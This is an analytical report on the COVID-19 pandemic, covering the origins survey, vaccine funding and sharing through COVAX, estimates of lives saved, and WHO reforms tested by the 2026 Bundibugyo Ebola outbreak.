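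*The Origin and Implications of the COVID-19 Pandemic* (Ackerman, Behlendorf and colleagues, 2024) reports an anonymous survey meant to draw out experts' candid views. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, an American think tank, sponsored it. The researchers invited 1,138 specialists, mostly virologists and epidemiologists, from six regions in proportion to each region's scientific output, and presented the scenarios in random order. They excluded countries that the campaign group Freedom House rates as "not free", including China and Russia, because experts there might fear retaliation. They received 168 usable replies from 47 countries.

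On average the experts gave a natural origin a 77% chance and a research accident 21%. The median for a natural origin was higher, at 90%, because a sceptical minority pulled the average down. One in five put the chance of another origin at 50% or more. Virologists and epidemiologists did not differ significantly. About half of all respondents thought major gaps remained in the research.

People argued fiercely about the survey online. According to Medical Brief, some called it an "important global survey" and others a "fake study". The study was real, but only 15% of those invited completed it, and people with strong views may have been more likely to reply. More importantly, the respondents had not seen the missing records either. The 21% figure therefore reflects how experts interpret incomplete evidence, and surveying more of them would not supply those records.

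Knowing how the pandemic began would change some policies. If the cause proved to be a research accident, 74% of the experts would change their views on how to prevent the first human infection, against 46% if it proved to be natural. But because both explanations are plausible, governments already have good reason to make laboratories safer and control the wildlife trade more tightly. The unfinished inquiry probably does more harm to the next inquiry than to current policy, since governments have now seen that a host country can refuse to cooperate and face few consequences.

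### What worked

Scientists cooperated much better than their governments did. Once the genome was public, laboratories anywhere could design a test without handling the virus. The sequence was a best-effort good, meaning that one laboratory could supply it to everyone with a single upload. But laboratories abroad could not use it until someone shared it, as the delay in Shanghai showed.

The success of a joint drug trial depends on the sum of its participants' efforts. The uncertainty in a trial's result shrinks with the square root of the number of patients, so one trial with 10,000 patients is ten times as precise as a trial with 100. The WHO's Solidarity trial pooled more than 11,000 patients from 30 countries in its first phase. It found that four drugs then in use, including hydroxychloroquine and remdesivir, did little or nothing for people in hospital. This finding was disappointing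 but valuable, and the many small trials that Hanney and colleagues describe as wasteful could not have established it. Hospitals also had a reason to join, since their patients got access to the drugs and their doctors learned whether the drugs worked. However, *Multi-country collaboration in responding to global infectious disease threats* lists research and information sharing among the areas where weak cooperation slowed the recovery.

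Central banks coordinated much better than the G7. In March 2020, companies and banks around the world rushed to get dollars, which only the US Federal Reserve can create. Under a swap line, the Federal Reserve lends dollars to a foreign central bank in exchange for that bank's currency, and the foreign central bank lends the dollars to its own commercial banks. On 15 March, the Federal Reserve and five other central banks made their existing swap lines cheaper. On 19 March, the Federal Reserve opened temporary lines to nine more central banks, and the panic eased over the following weeks.

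Existing arrangements and self-interest, rather than greater public spirit, may explain why central bankers coordinated better than health ministers. The swap lines dated from the 2007–08 financial crisis, so central banks already had the contracts and were used to using them. The Federal Reserve was also protecting American markets, because foreign banks that couldn't borrow dollars would have sold American assets to raise them. It chose its partners, and neither China nor most poor countries got a line. Government spending stayed largely national, despite appeals such as *The Pandemic Requires a Coordinated Global Economic Response* (García Herrero, 2020).

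Reporting an outbreak has almost none of these advantages. The country that gives the warning suffers most of the resulting losses, nobody else can give it as early, and in 2020 no standing arrangement existed to compensate that country.

### Making early reporting pay

One Health Trust (2010) suggested offering countries that report outbreaks medical and diagnostic help, and money to offset their costs, including lost trade. The meningitis results support the first suggestion. Compensation for lost trade is less tested. A fund large enough to sway a small tourist economy would be too small to influence China, and generous payments might tempt a government to exaggerate an outbreak or neglect prevention. According to WHO's *Member States advance negotiations on pathogen access and benefit-sharing* (2026), member states were still negotiating another possible reward in September 2026, a share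 of the products made from the pathogens they supply.

For a large, rich country, raising the chance that a hidden outbreak will be discovered looks more promising. Other countries can test arriving passengers or aircraft waste water without anyone's permission, and they can protect doctors who speak out abroad. A government has little to gain from hiding an outbreak if it expects to be found out within days. However, detection abroad comes later than a report from the source would, so it is most useful as a deterrent to concealment.

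Researchers could test whether the Omicron travel bans discouraged countries from reporting, as the WHO feared. Public databases record when a laboratory took a sample and when it shared the sequence. If the bans had this effect, the gap between the two dates should have grown after November 2021, and more so in countries that depend on tourism. Influenza sequences from the same laboratories could serve as the control, as measles did in the meningitis study, because a cut in a laboratory's budget would slow both. Interviews with the officials who approve such releases would help to show whether they think about trade at all, or mostly about their own superiors. Research should then establish which incentives, and how large, would make it worthwhile for both a government and the official who approves the report to disclose an outbreak in its first week.

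## Why were vaccines developed fast and shared slowly?

A share of the vaccines could reward countries for reporting outbreaks early, but only if the doses arrive in time. Britain authorised the vaccine made by Pfizer and the German company BioNTech on 2 December 2020, 326 days after the virus's genome became public. The previous record for a new vaccine was about four years, for mumps in the 1960s. Sharing went much worse. By 8 December 2021, a year after the first public vaccination, 69% of people in high-income countries had received a full course, compared with under 4% in low-income countries (Watson, Barnsley and colleagues, 2022, *Global impact of the first year of COVID-19 vaccination*).

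### Where the time went

Scientists had done much of the work before the virus appeared. In 2005 Katalin Karikó and Drew Weissman showed how to alter messenger RNA (mRNA), which carries instructions for making proteins, so that it did not set off a harmful immune reaction. Researchers working on MERS later found a small change that holds a coronavirus's spike protein in the shape the immune system needs to recognise. An Oxford team had spent years building what Rietveld and colleagues describe as a platform for "disease X", a germ nobody had yet seen. With a platform, developers keep most of the vaccine the same and insert a new piece of genetic code.

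The American company Moderna gave a volunteer the first dose of its mRNA vaccine on 16 March 2020, 65 days after the genome became public. Trials took most of the remaining 261 days. Developers normally test a vaccine for safety in dozens of people, then for immune response in hundreds, then for protection in many thousands. They stop between phases to study the results and raise money. In 2020 companies overlapped the phases, and regulators reviewed data as they came in.

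The pandemic itself also sped up the trials, because a vaccine trial ends when enough participants have caught the disease. Pfizer's trial had about 43,000 participants, and its main result came from the 170 who fell ill, 162 of whom had received a placebo and 8 the vaccine. The two groups were about the same size, so the vaccine's efficacy was 1 − 8/162, or 95%. If infections had been a tenth as common, Pfizer would have needed ten times as many volunteers or ten times as long.

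### Paying for vaccines that might fail

Companies rarely build a factory for a product that may not work, so governments and charities took on much of that risk in 2020. Several governments and foundations had launched the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI) in 2017, after the West African Ebola epidemic. CEPI announced funding for three vaccine candidates on 23 January 2020, a week before the WHO declared an emergency. In May, CEPI promised the American company Novavax up to $384 million.

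The United States spent far more. It announced Operation Warp Speed on 15 May 2020 and, within three months, had made deals worth over $9 billion for six vaccines based on three technologies.

| Date in 2020 | Company | Value of deal, up to | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 May | AstraZeneca (Oxford's vaccine) | $1.2 billion | In use in Britain from January 2021, never authorised in the US |
| 7 July | Novavax | $1.6 billion | Authorised in the US in July 2022 |
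| 22 July | Pfizer | $1.95 billion | Authorised in the US in December 2020 |
| 31 July | Sanofi and GSK | $2.1 billion | Approved in the EU in November 2022 |
| 5 August | Johnson & Johnson | $1 billion | Authorised in the US in February 2021 |
| 11 August | Moderna | $1.5 billion | Authorised in the US in December 2020 |

The deals divided the risk of failure differently. Pfizer would be paid only if regulators authorised its vaccine, so the company would have borne most of the loss if the vaccine had failed. Moderna, unlike Pfizer, also received nearly $1 billion towards development, which the government would have lost if Moderna's vaccine had failed.

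All six vaccines eventually received authorization from at least one regulator, but nobody could have known in advance that they would. The University of Queensland dropped one of CEPI's first three candidates in December 2020 because it caused false positive HIV tests in volunteers, and Merck abandoned both of its vaccines a month later.

Suppose each candidate costs $2 billion in advance and has an independent 30% chance of success. The chance that at least one of *n* candidates works is then 1 − 0.7*ⁿ*. To value success, we can use the lowest estimate of the vaccines' benefits in *Global return-on-investment of COVID-19 vaccines in the first year* (Benjamin, Barnsley and colleagues, 2026), which is $4.82 trillion for the year, or about $400 billion a month. Suppose, cautiously, that if every candidate failed, the world would wait only one more month for another vaccine.

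| Candidates | Chance that at least one works | Added by the last candidate | Value of that addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30 points | $120 billion |
| 2 | 51% | 21 points | $84 billion |
| 4 | 76% | 10 points | $41 billion |
| 6 | 88% | 5 points | $20 billion |

Even the sixth candidate is worth ten times its price. The $400 billion figure may be far too high, because it depends on a disputed estimate of lives saved. But even if the true figure were a twentieth as large, the sixth candidate would pay for itself as long as the delay it might prevent was longer than two months.

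The weakest assumption is that the candidates would succeed or fail independently. Nearly all the leading ones targeted the spike protein, so they could all have failed together. If the chance of such a shared failure were 20%, and each candidate still had a 30% chance of success overall, six candidates would give a 75% chance of at least one success, compared with 88% if they were independent. This is a reason to pay for vaccines that work in different ways, but not to buy fewer.

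Benjamin and colleagues estimate that developing, making and delivering the vaccines cost $79.4 billion, including $42.7 billion in advance purchases. By their figures, about 90% of the value of the health gains went to high-income countries, partly because their method assigns a higher monetary value to a year of health in a richer country. Rich governments therefore had ample reason to pay for vaccines even if they considered only the benefits to their own countries. A vaccine's design is a best-effort good, but each dose can go to only one person.

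### COVAX and the queue

The WHO, CEPI and Gavi, an organisation that helps poorer countries get vaccines, set up COVAX in 2020 to pool the world's vaccine orders. They planned for countries to share the risk of backing many candidate vaccines and to receive doses roughly in proportion to population, until each had enough for 20% of its people. Richer members would pay for their own doses, and donors would cover doses for 92 poorer economies.

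For rich countries, COVAX was insurance in case the vaccines they had ordered directly from companies failed. They could join and still make their own deals, and most did. Britain had arranged to buy 100 million doses of Oxford's vaccine by May 2020, and Canada ordered enough doses of various vaccines to cover its population several times over. COVAX's fund for poorer countries did not reach $2 billion until November, after companies had promised much of their early output to others. Once the direct orders succeeded, rich countries no longer needed the insurance and had little selfish reason to let COVAX go first.

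COVAX also relied heavily on one manufacturer, the Serum Institute of India, which made Oxford's vaccine under licence. The first COVAX shipment reached Ghana on 24 February 2021. A month later, as infections surged in India, the government held back exports, and the institute did not resume supplies to COVAX until November. Watson and colleagues add that drug companies failed to meet their contracts with COVAX and that some doses arrived unpredictably and close to their expiry dates.

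Rietveld and colleagues report that by September 2021, COVAX had cut its forecast for the year from 2 billion doses to 1.45 billion. It delivered less than half of its original target by the end of 2021 and reached its billionth dose in mid-January 2022. It had delivered nearly 2 billion when it closed two years later.

The G7's promised donations did not make up the difference, and campaigners called them "too small, too slow and too narrow". Many rich countries were offering third doses while health workers elsewhere waited for their first. There were also obstacles besides supply. Pfizer's vaccine at first had to be stored at −70°C, which few rural clinics could manage, and many people did not want to be vaccinated.

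Ordering early through direct deals was justified because the deals paid for factories. If every government had waited for COVAX to raise money, there might have been fewer doses to share. But this doesn't justify keeping the whole early supply. A government could have paid for a factory and still agreed in the contract that a tenth of each month's output would go elsewhere.

India and South Africa proposed in October 2020 that the World Trade Organization suspend patents on COVID-19 products. Watson and colleagues also want companies to share intellectual property sooner. But patents were probably not the main obstacle in 2021. Moderna had promised in October 2020 not to enforce its COVID-19 patents during the pandemic, but no other company soon began making Moderna's vaccine in bulk. Manufacturers also needed equipment, ingredients and staff who knew the process. AstraZeneca helped the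 Serum Institute meet these needs, and the institute made more than a billion doses.

### How many lives did the vaccines save?

Estimates of the lives saved differ enormously, even though they concern the same vaccines.

| Estimate | Period | Deaths averted |
|---|---|---|
| Watson and colleagues, using reported deaths | December 2020 to December 2021 | 14.4 million |
| Watson and colleagues, using excess deaths | Same | 19.8 million |
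| Ioannidis and colleagues | 2020 to October 2024 | 2.5 million |

Watson and colleagues fitted an epidemic model to deaths in 185 countries and territories, excluding China, then reran it without vaccines. John Ioannidis and colleagues (2025) used a simpler method. For each age group, they combined estimates of how many vaccinated people were exposed to the virus, how often infection was fatal and how well the vaccines prevented death.

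HealthDay's headline, *COVID vaccines saved more than 25 million lives, mostly seniors*, overstates the second result by a factor of ten. The article itself gives one death averted for every 5,400 doses, and people had received about 13.6 billion doses, which works out to about 2.5 million deaths averted.

The gap between the studies is wider than the table shows. Ioannidis and colleagues attribute 57% of the deaths averted to the Omicron period, which began just as the year Watson studied was ending. That leaves about 1.1 million deaths averted before Omicron. Watson's two figures for roughly the same months are 13 and 18 times as high.

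The choice between reported and excess deaths explains only the difference between 14.4 and 19.8 million. Watson and colleagues attribute 15.5 million of their 19.8 million averted deaths to direct protection of the people vaccinated, so reduced transmission is not the main source of the gap either.

Much of the rest comes from multiplying several assumptions together. The numbers below are invented, for a million vaccinated people in their seventies.

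| | Higher assumptions | Lower assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Would have caught the virus without a vaccine | 50% | 15% |
| Would have died if infected | 3% | 1.5% |
| Deaths the vaccine prevents among those infected | 90% | 75% |
| **Deaths averted** | **13,500** | **about 1,700** |

No single assumption differs by much more than a factor of three, yet the results differ by a factor of eight. The assumption in the first row matters most, and it is also where Watson's model is most open to doubt. The model assumes that without vaccines people would have mixed exactly as they did. But in 2021 many governments lifted restrictions because people were vaccinated, so the model has unvaccinated populations returning to offices and restaurants during the Delta wave.

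Watson and colleagues estimate that vaccines averted 8.0 million deaths in high-income countries, which had about 2.5 million excess deaths from the start of the pandemic to December 2021. Long before another 8 million people had died, governments would have brought back restrictions and frightened people would have stayed at home. Watson and colleagues acknowledge that they made no allowance for this, because nobody can predict how people would have reacted. Their estimate is best read as the deaths vaccines prevented given how freely people were living. Without vaccines, some of the harm would have come from longer lockdowns instead of deaths.

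The lower estimate is also doubtful, because it depends on lower fatality rates than most epidemiologists accept, which Ioannidis has long argued for. In 2024 researchers at the WHO's European office estimated that vaccines had directly saved about 1.6 million lives by March 2023 in 34 European countries and territories. That would leave only 0.9 million for the rest of the world, including India and the Americas, which seems implausible. The true figure for the first year is probably several million, well below 19.8 million and well above 1.1 million.

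The vaccines were good value on either estimate of deaths averted. Dividing the $79.4 billion by 1.1 million deaths gives about $72,000 per death averted. Ioannidis and colleagues estimate that those people gained about six years of life on average, so each year cost around $12,000, less than half of what Britain's health service usually allows a treatment to cost per year of life. With Watson's estimate of 19.8 million, each death averted cost about $4,000.

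### What wider sharing would have changed

Watson and colleagues also estimated that COVAX would have averted another 156,900 deaths if it had met its target of vaccinating 20% of people in each of the poorer countries it served. Meeting the WHO's target of 40% in every country would have averted another 599,300. These gains would have increased the model's total of deaths averted by only 0.8% and 3%, but the increases in low-income countries would have been 45% and 111%.

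The totals are small partly because the model multiplies each country's actual vaccinations by a constant, so a country that began late still begins late. The model therefore can't be used to estimate what doses would have done in India before the Delta wave. It also adds doses without taking them from any other country, although in early 2021 a dose for one country usually meant one fewer for another.

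CIDRAP's *Global COVID vaccination saved 2.4 million lives in first 8 months* describes a study of 141 countries that comes closer to the real choice. It estimates that equitable distribution would have saved about a quarter more lives, 3.03 million instead of 2.4 million. The study also assigns each life a monetary value based on the country's income, from $60,000 in Afghanistan to $9.4 million in Switzerland. By that measure, saving one person in Switzerland is worth more than saving 150 in Afghanistan, so using these values to decide who gets vaccines first would build in a preference for richer countries.

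Watson's model finds that doses averted more deaths on average in rich countries, which have older populations and used more effective vaccines. That average covers the first doses as well as the last, so it doesn't show that sharing wastes doses. By the summer of 2021, rich countries were vaccinating healthy people in their twenties, who were hundreds of times less likely to die of an infection than someone of 75. According to Ioannidis and colleagues, about 90% of the lives saved were of people aged 60 or over. Their estimate of total lives saved is much lower than Watson's, but the age breakdown strengthens the case for sharing, since most of the doses that went to young adults could have gone to old people abroad with few extra deaths at home.

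### A vaccine in 100 days

In 2021 the G7 countries backed the 100 Days Mission, a goal to have tests, treatments and vaccines ready within 100 days of identifying a pandemic threat. CEPI's *100 Days Mission* reports that a COVID-19 vaccine on that schedule could have prevented over 15 million hospitalisations by the end of 2021 in lower-middle-income countries alone. That benefit would have depended on those countries receiving the doses.

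The goal faced a hard test in 2026, when the Democratic Republic of the Congo declared an outbreak of Bundibugyo virus, a relative of the better-known Zaire species of Ebola, on 15 May. Scientists had known of the virus since 2007, but there was no approved vaccine. By 29 November the country had confirmed 12,366 cases and 6,082 deaths, according to Xinhua's *First vaccine targeting Bundibugyo Ebola virus enters efficacy trial in DR Congo* (2026).

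Lurie and Kelland (2026), who work for CEPI, describe its response in *100 days into the Bundibugyo emergency, unprecedented speed is still not enough*. CEPI activated networks of laboratories, manufacturers and trial sites within three days of the international emergency declaration and funded three vaccines within two weeks. The Serum Institute took 14 days to make enough vaccine substance for the first trials of Oxford's candidate. Volunteers received the first doses 80 days after the first reported case, less than half the time it took in the West African epidemic.

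Compared with COVID-19, however, the response was no faster.

| | COVID-19 mRNA vaccines, days from public genome | Bundibugyo vaccines, days from first reported case |
|---|---|---|
| First dose in a volunteer | 65 | 80 |
| First large efficacy trial of a new vaccine | 198 | About 209 |
| First authorisation | 326 | None by day 209 |

The comparison is harsh on the Bundibugyo response, which had far less money and had to run its trial during an epidemic in a poor country, the Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC). Researchers had also been testing Ervebo, the existing vaccine against Zaire Ebola, in the DRC since October. Manufacturing went well, and about 620,000 doses of Oxford's vaccine had been made by the time it entered the efficacy trial on 30 November, according to CEPI's *First vaccine designed for Bundibugyo ebolavirus begins efficacy testing in DRC* (2026).

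The table also shows where time would have to be saved to meet the 100-day goal. If the first volunteer gets a dose on day 65, 35 days remain. In Pfizer's trial, people got their second dose 21 days after the first, and the main result counted only infections from a week after that. A conventional efficacy trial of a two-dose vaccine therefore can't fit. Regulators would instead have to release a vaccine because it produces the right immune response and closely resembles one that has already worked, much as they do with each year's influenza vaccine. That seems feasible for a new coronavirus, but if the virus came from a family with no successful vaccine, nobody would know which immune response to look for.

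Releasing a vaccine on such evidence is a gamble, and whether it is worth taking depends on the disease. If a virus kills half of those it infects, people at high risk should probably take a vaccine that has a fair chance of working, even before a trial has finished. For a disease as mild in young people as COVID-19, a rare side effect could outweigh the benefit to them.

The *100 Days Mission Implementation Report* (January 2026) judged that the target was "not yet achievable in many areas". The International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat, the temporary body that tracks the target and produced the report, found that research funding had fallen again, with the steepest cuts to treatments. The United States had closed Project NextGen, its programme for better COVID-19 vaccines, and its centres for discovering antiviral drugs. By August, CEPI lacked $128 million for its Bundibugyo work,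 less than a tenth of what the United States promised Moderna for its first 100 million doses.

CEPI still tries to fund several vaccine candidates at once. In August, it agreed to provide up to $16.5 million for a fifth Bundibugyo vaccine, which uses a different technology, according to CEPI's *African Bundibugyo ebolavirus vaccine candidate to be advanced to clinical trials* (2026). In September, Norway and Britain together pledged up to $240 million towards CEPI's 2027–2031 plans, according to CEPI (2026).

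### Promises that hold in a shortage

Developing a vaccine faster would not by itself get it to poor countries sooner, and it could make access more unequal in the first months if factories could not keep up with demand. Governments can agree to share doses while nobody knows who will need them. But once there is a shortage, a minister who exports vaccine while her own citizens are dying may lose her job, and a court abroad can do little to make her honor the agreement.

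Some arrangements depend less on goodwill during a pandemic. Doses already stored in several countries are harder for one government to seize, though a stockpile works only against a known disease. Gavi describes one example, its new mpox stockpile, in *How a new global mpox vaccine stockpile could help the world respond*. Factories on every continent would prevent one country's export ban from stopping most of the supply, as India's did, but they need orders between pandemics to stay open. A funder could also require a company to send a fixed share of each batch abroad from the first day. WHO member states are negotiating a similar arrangement in exchange for sharing pathogens.

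Past shortages offer some evidence about whether arrangements for sharing vaccines hold when supply is short. When cholera vaccine ran short in October 2022, the group that manages the global stockpile cut the standard course from two doses to one so that more people could have some protection. The arrangement survived, but rich countries did not need the vaccine. The 2009 influenza pandemic is a better test, because rich countries wanted the same doses as everyone else and bought most of the early supply.

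Researchers could compare the contracts and delivery records from these shortages with COVAX's, noting who broke each promise, when, and what consequences they faced. They could also give officials and company lawyers a simulated shortage and ask them to find a way out of each proposed agreement. The research should identify which arrangements would still deliver vaccine to countries without factories when the countries with factories do not yet have enough for their own people.

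## Have governments and international bodies learned from the pandemic?

Since 2021, governments have been trying to write rules for sharing vaccines into international law, which they would have to agree on before the next shortage. They have also changed the rules on health emergencies, and a few have begun to assess the risks of every kind of catastrophe. Whether they have learned from the pandemic depends on how much of this work lasts and whether it helps in a real outbreak, and the 2026 Ebola epidemic is its first hard test.

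### Why reform follows disasters and then stops

Political scientists call a sudden disaster that draws attention to a problem a focusing event. In Thomas Birkland's definition, it is rare and harmful, and the public learns of it at about the same time as policymakers. John Kingdon's work from the 1980s explains why attention alone does not produce reform, which also needs favourable politics and a proposal that specialists have already worked out. A "policy window" opens when all three come together, but it soon closes because other problems compete for attention or people assume that one new law has solved the problem.

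Health officials describe a cycle of panic and neglect, in which governments spend heavily during an outbreak and cut back once it fades, as Britain and California did with their stockpiles.

This theory is hard to refute as usually told, because if a reform passes, the window was open, and if it fails, the window had closed. The theory can be tested if it is used to predict which reforms will last. A rule that takes effect unless a government objects needs attention only once. A treaty that governments must negotiate, sign and ratify needs it several times over many years, and a budget needs it every year. If the theory is right, rules that take effect by default should have done best since COVID-19, and budgets worst.

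### The amended health rules

WHO members adopted amendments to the International Health Regulations (IHR) on 1 June 2024. The amendments add a higher level of alarm, the "pandemic emergency", above the existing public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC). The Director-General can declare one if a communicable disease is already a PHEIC and meets four further conditions:

- it has spread widely to and within several countries, or is at high risk of doing so
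- it exceeds the capacity of their health systems, or is at high risk of doing so
- it causes substantial social or economic disruption, or is at high risk of doing so
- it requires rapid, equitable and better coordinated international action

Because high risk is enough, the Director-General can declare the new level before hospitals are full. But in January 2020 the WHO's expert committee asked for an intermediate level, for outbreaks that are worrying but not yet a PHEIC. The new level is above a PHEIC, so it doesn't cover those outbreaks.

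The amendments also set up a committee of states to support implementation, and a mechanism to help poorer countries find money. They do not fix the main weaknesses of January 2020. The WHO still needs a government's permission to send investigators, and a government that reports late still faces no penalty. Even on their own preparedness, the only report that states must submit is a yearly self-assessment, according to KFF's *The International Health Regulations and the U.S.*

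The amendments did have one procedural advantage, in that they bound even governments that had lost interest. According to South Centre (2025), a think tank of developing countries, they bound every member that did not reject them by 19 July 2025, and they took effect that September.

The United States rejected the 2024 amendments to the International Health Regulations on 18 July 2025. It had first proposed revising the rules, with forty other countries, and had welcomed the result, as *The United States Endorses Amendments to the International Health Regulations* (2024) recounts. The WHO can only recommend lockdowns, but HHS's *The United States Rejects Amendments to International Health Regulations* (2025), the health department's announcement, claims that the amendments would let it order them worldwide. Italy and Israel were among the few other countries that rejected the amendments.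 The United States changed its position after electing a new president, although the text had not changed, which fits Kingdon's view that politics alone can close a policy window.

### An agreement that nobody can sign

The World Health Assembly, the annual meeting of the WHO's members, adopted the Pandemic Agreement on 20 May 2025. Countries that join would have to:

- plan for preventing and detecting outbreaks, including those that start in animals
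- protect and train health workers
- develop policies for attaching conditions on access to the research they fund
- encourage manufacturing in more parts of the world
- avoid hoarding medical products beyond their expected needs in a pandemic emergency

Phrases such as "as appropriate" soften many of these duties. The agreement also states that it gives the WHO no power to impose lockdowns, travel bans or vaccination.

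The firmest promise is on pathogen access and benefit-sharing (PABS), under which countries would quickly share samples and genetic sequences of dangerous pathogens. In a pandemic emergency, participating manufacturers would aim to give the WHO access to 20% of their vaccines, treatments and tests as they made them. They would donate at least half of that and sell the rest at affordable prices.

The pandemic agreement does not yet bind any country. Negotiators left the details to an annex, which they have not finished. *General Assembly adopts pandemic declaration, but not by consensus* (Global Issues, 2026) reports that the agreement cannot open for signature until they do. Sixty countries must then ratify it before it takes effect.

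This arrangement gives both sides leverage. If governments could ratify first and settle the annex later, poorer countries might be bound by the rest of the agreement without getting the benefits they joined for. But a dispute over one article also delays the duties on prevention, health workers and manufacturing, which have little to do with it.

### Two ways to share a virus

The World Health Assembly had wanted the pathogen access and benefit-sharing (PABS) annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement by May 2026, but on 22 May it gave negotiators another year. In July the Africa Group and the European Union presented rival systems. The table draws on Buder (2026), *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement*, and Cullinan (2026), *Pandemic Talks*.

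| | Africa Group's "federated" model | European Union's "hybrid" model |
|---|---|---|
| Where genetic data stay | With the country or a regional centre, which runs the analysis and releases only the results | In a mix of existing databases |
| Who can use them | Registered users who accept the terms | Different users, under different rules |
| When duties to share benefits begin | When a user gets access | Depends on the user and on whether there is an emergency |
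| Sharing outside the system | Not allowed | Allowed |

The models have more in common than one would expect from the argument. Buder notes that both include a laboratory network coordinated by the WHO, legally binding contracts, and permanent identifiers for tracing where a sample or sequence came from. In its May decision, the Assembly also told negotiators to develop binding contracts, so purely voluntary benefit-sharing now looks unlikely.

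The remaining dispute is mainly about when a contract should apply. In December 2025, more than 80 countries proposed standard contracts that would take effect from the first access. The EU and other rich countries replied that this would burden small companies and slow research that might never lead to a product. African negotiators see the exceptions as loopholes, and Algeria, speaking for them, warned that parallel channels could preserve "the status quo that failed during COVID" (Cullinan, 2026, *Pandemic Talks Consider Two Opposing Models for Pathogen Sharing*).

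Speed is a concern with the federated model, particularly for vaccine designers, who need the sequence itself. In January 2020, laboratories worldwide could start work because they could download it. The model's supporters point to a European project that answers queries across 22 countries in 5 to 30 minutes, which would suit a researcher who only wants to know how common a mutation is.

The hybrid model has little leverage over companies if they can get a sequence elsewhere without signing a contract. Suppose a virus has reached ten countries and each has an independent 20% chance of publishing a sequence without conditions. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%. The federated model has the same weakness unless nearly every country joins and follows its rules.

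*WHO PABS Annex Negotiations* (Love, 2026) offers a way around this. Governments would let a company sell pandemic products only if it had signed a contract with the WHO, regardless of where it got the virus. This seems easier to enforce, since a company can hide which sequence it used but not that it is selling a vaccine. However, it relies on governments with large markets to reject a vaccine their own citizens want if the maker has not signed. It also weakens the incentive to share early, because a country would receive its doses whether or not it had shared anything.

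The negotiations have made some progress since July. *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026), written for an advocacy group that sides with developing countries, reports that countries came close in September to agreeing on a sequence of steps: assess the risk, notify the WHO, share the material through designated bodies and attach identifiers. They did not agree on whether any of these steps would be compulsory. Many developing countries won't accept a duty to share until they know what they will get, and some rich countries want access to pathogens that cause smaller emergencies without promising products in return.

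In November, member states recommitted to the May 2027 deadline, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026).

### The United Nations vote and the American exit

The UN General Assembly failed to adopt a political declaration on pandemics by consensus on 25 September 2026, even though such declarations bind no one and are therefore much easier to agree on than treaties. The United States objected to what it called "divisive ideologies" and to references to the PABS talks. ABC News' *UN tries to build momentum on pandemic preparedness* (2026) reports that the European Union also complained, among other things, that the text did too little to make spending accountable. On 12 October the Assembly adopted the declaration by 153 votes to 3, with Argentina, Israel and the United States voting against and New Zealand and Paraguay abstaining.

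The vote can be read optimistically, since most of the world still supports cooperation on pandemics, at least when it requires no sacrifice. But one of the three opponents is the country that spent the most on COVID-19 vaccines, and its companies would probably make many of the vaccines for the next pandemic.

The United States has also left the WHO. President Trump ordered the withdrawal on his first day back in office in January 2025, and it took effect a year later. The United States had been the WHO's largest contributor, and the WHO cut its planned budget for 2026–27 by about a fifth, to $4.2 billion. American scientists can still share data with the WHO if their government allows it, but the United States no longer has a vote on the WHO's rules or a duty to fund it.

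### Where the money went

In 2022, governments set up the Pandemic Fund at the World Bank to help poorer countries build laboratories, surveillance and a trained workforce. Its first two rounds of grants, in 2023 and 2024, came to $885 million. The WHO and the World Bank had estimated that these countries needed an extra $10.5 billion a year from abroad. The grants covered about 4% of that need over those two years, not counting other money they may have attracted.

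IHME estimates that aid for health fell from about $80 billion in 2021 to about $39 billion in 2025. Some decline was inevitable because much of the 2021 money paid for the response to COVID-19. The steep cuts of 2025, however, resulted mainly from the American government's decision to dismantle USAID, its aid agency. Some governments lost interest in preparedness, but the largest donor deliberately cut foreign aid in general, so neglect is only part of the explanation.

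### Ebola as a test

The Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC) declared its Bundibugyo outbreak eight months after the amended health rules took effect. The epidemic tests the WHO's ability to raise the alarm and the capacity of two neighbouring countries, but not the Pandemic Agreement, which is not in force, or the "pandemic emergency" level, which the WHO has not used.

In *Operational epidemiology of the early phase of the 2026 Bundibugyo virus disease*, Akem and Oben (2026) reconstruct the first weeks of the outbreak from public documents. The first patient they could identify, a health worker in Ituri province, fell ill on 24 April. On 5 May a social media post reported unexplained deaths, and local officials sent a formal alert on 8 May. A laboratory in Kinshasa detected an ebolavirus on 14 May, 20 days after the health worker fell ill, and the government declared an outbreak the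 next day.

Even 20 days is probably an underestimate. Reuters' *Ebola likely circulating in Congo for 2 months* (2026) reports that the WHO later thought the outbreak had begun about two months before the declaration. By then the authorities had counted 246 suspected cases. The WHO had first described a "four-week detection gap", although the dates in its first notice, WHO (2026), are only 19 days apart.

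Much of the delay came from using the wrong test. The provincial laboratory tested 20 samples with a standard kit for the more common Zaire species, and all were negative. Staff then had to send samples to the capital through a conflict zone. Nuzzo (2026) points out in *Known pathogen, unprepared system* that tests for Bundibugyo existed but were not available where patients were falling ill. British planners had made a similar mistake before 2020, when they prepared for influenza rather than a coronavirus. Nuzzo recommends tests that cover whole families of viruses.

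The WHO raised the alarm quickly once laboratory tests had confirmed the outbreak. The Director-General declared a PHEIC on 17 May, 2 days after confirmation and 12 days after the WHO first heard of the outbreak. For COVID-19, the declaration came 30 days after the WHO first heard of it. In the West African epidemic, more than four months passed between the first official report and the declaration, and in the DRC's epidemic of 2018–20, nearly a year.

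There is little evidence that the reforms deserve the credit. The Director-General acted before the expert committee met, on 19 May. The rules already allowed this before the amendments, as long as the affected countries agreed. The decision was also easier than in January 2020, because officials knew how the virus spread and how often it killed. The WHO may well have learned from the criticism it received over COVID-19, but if so, it mainly changed how it uses the powers it already had.

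Uganda and the DRC confirmed their first cases on the same day. *Early Action Review of Detection, Notification, and Response Timeliness* (Kayiwa, Bbuye and colleagues, 2026) compares Uganda's performance with the 7-1-7 target. The table shows Uganda's results alongside those that Akem and Oben's dates imply for the DRC.

| Stage | Target | Uganda | DRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting the outbreak | 7 days | 6 days | 11 days |
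| Notifying the authorities | 1 day | Under 1 day | 3 days |
| Completing the first response | 7 days | 2 days | Confirmation alone took 7 days |

The comparison makes Uganda's performance look better than it was. Uganda's response is timed from 8 May, when an infected person crossed the border, while the DRC had to notice a disease that nobody was looking for. Most of the people who reviewed Uganda's performance also worked for its health ministry. Still, meeting all three targets is unusual. Kayiwa and colleagues cite a review of 41 events in five countries, in which 54% met the target for detection, 71% for notification and 49% for response.

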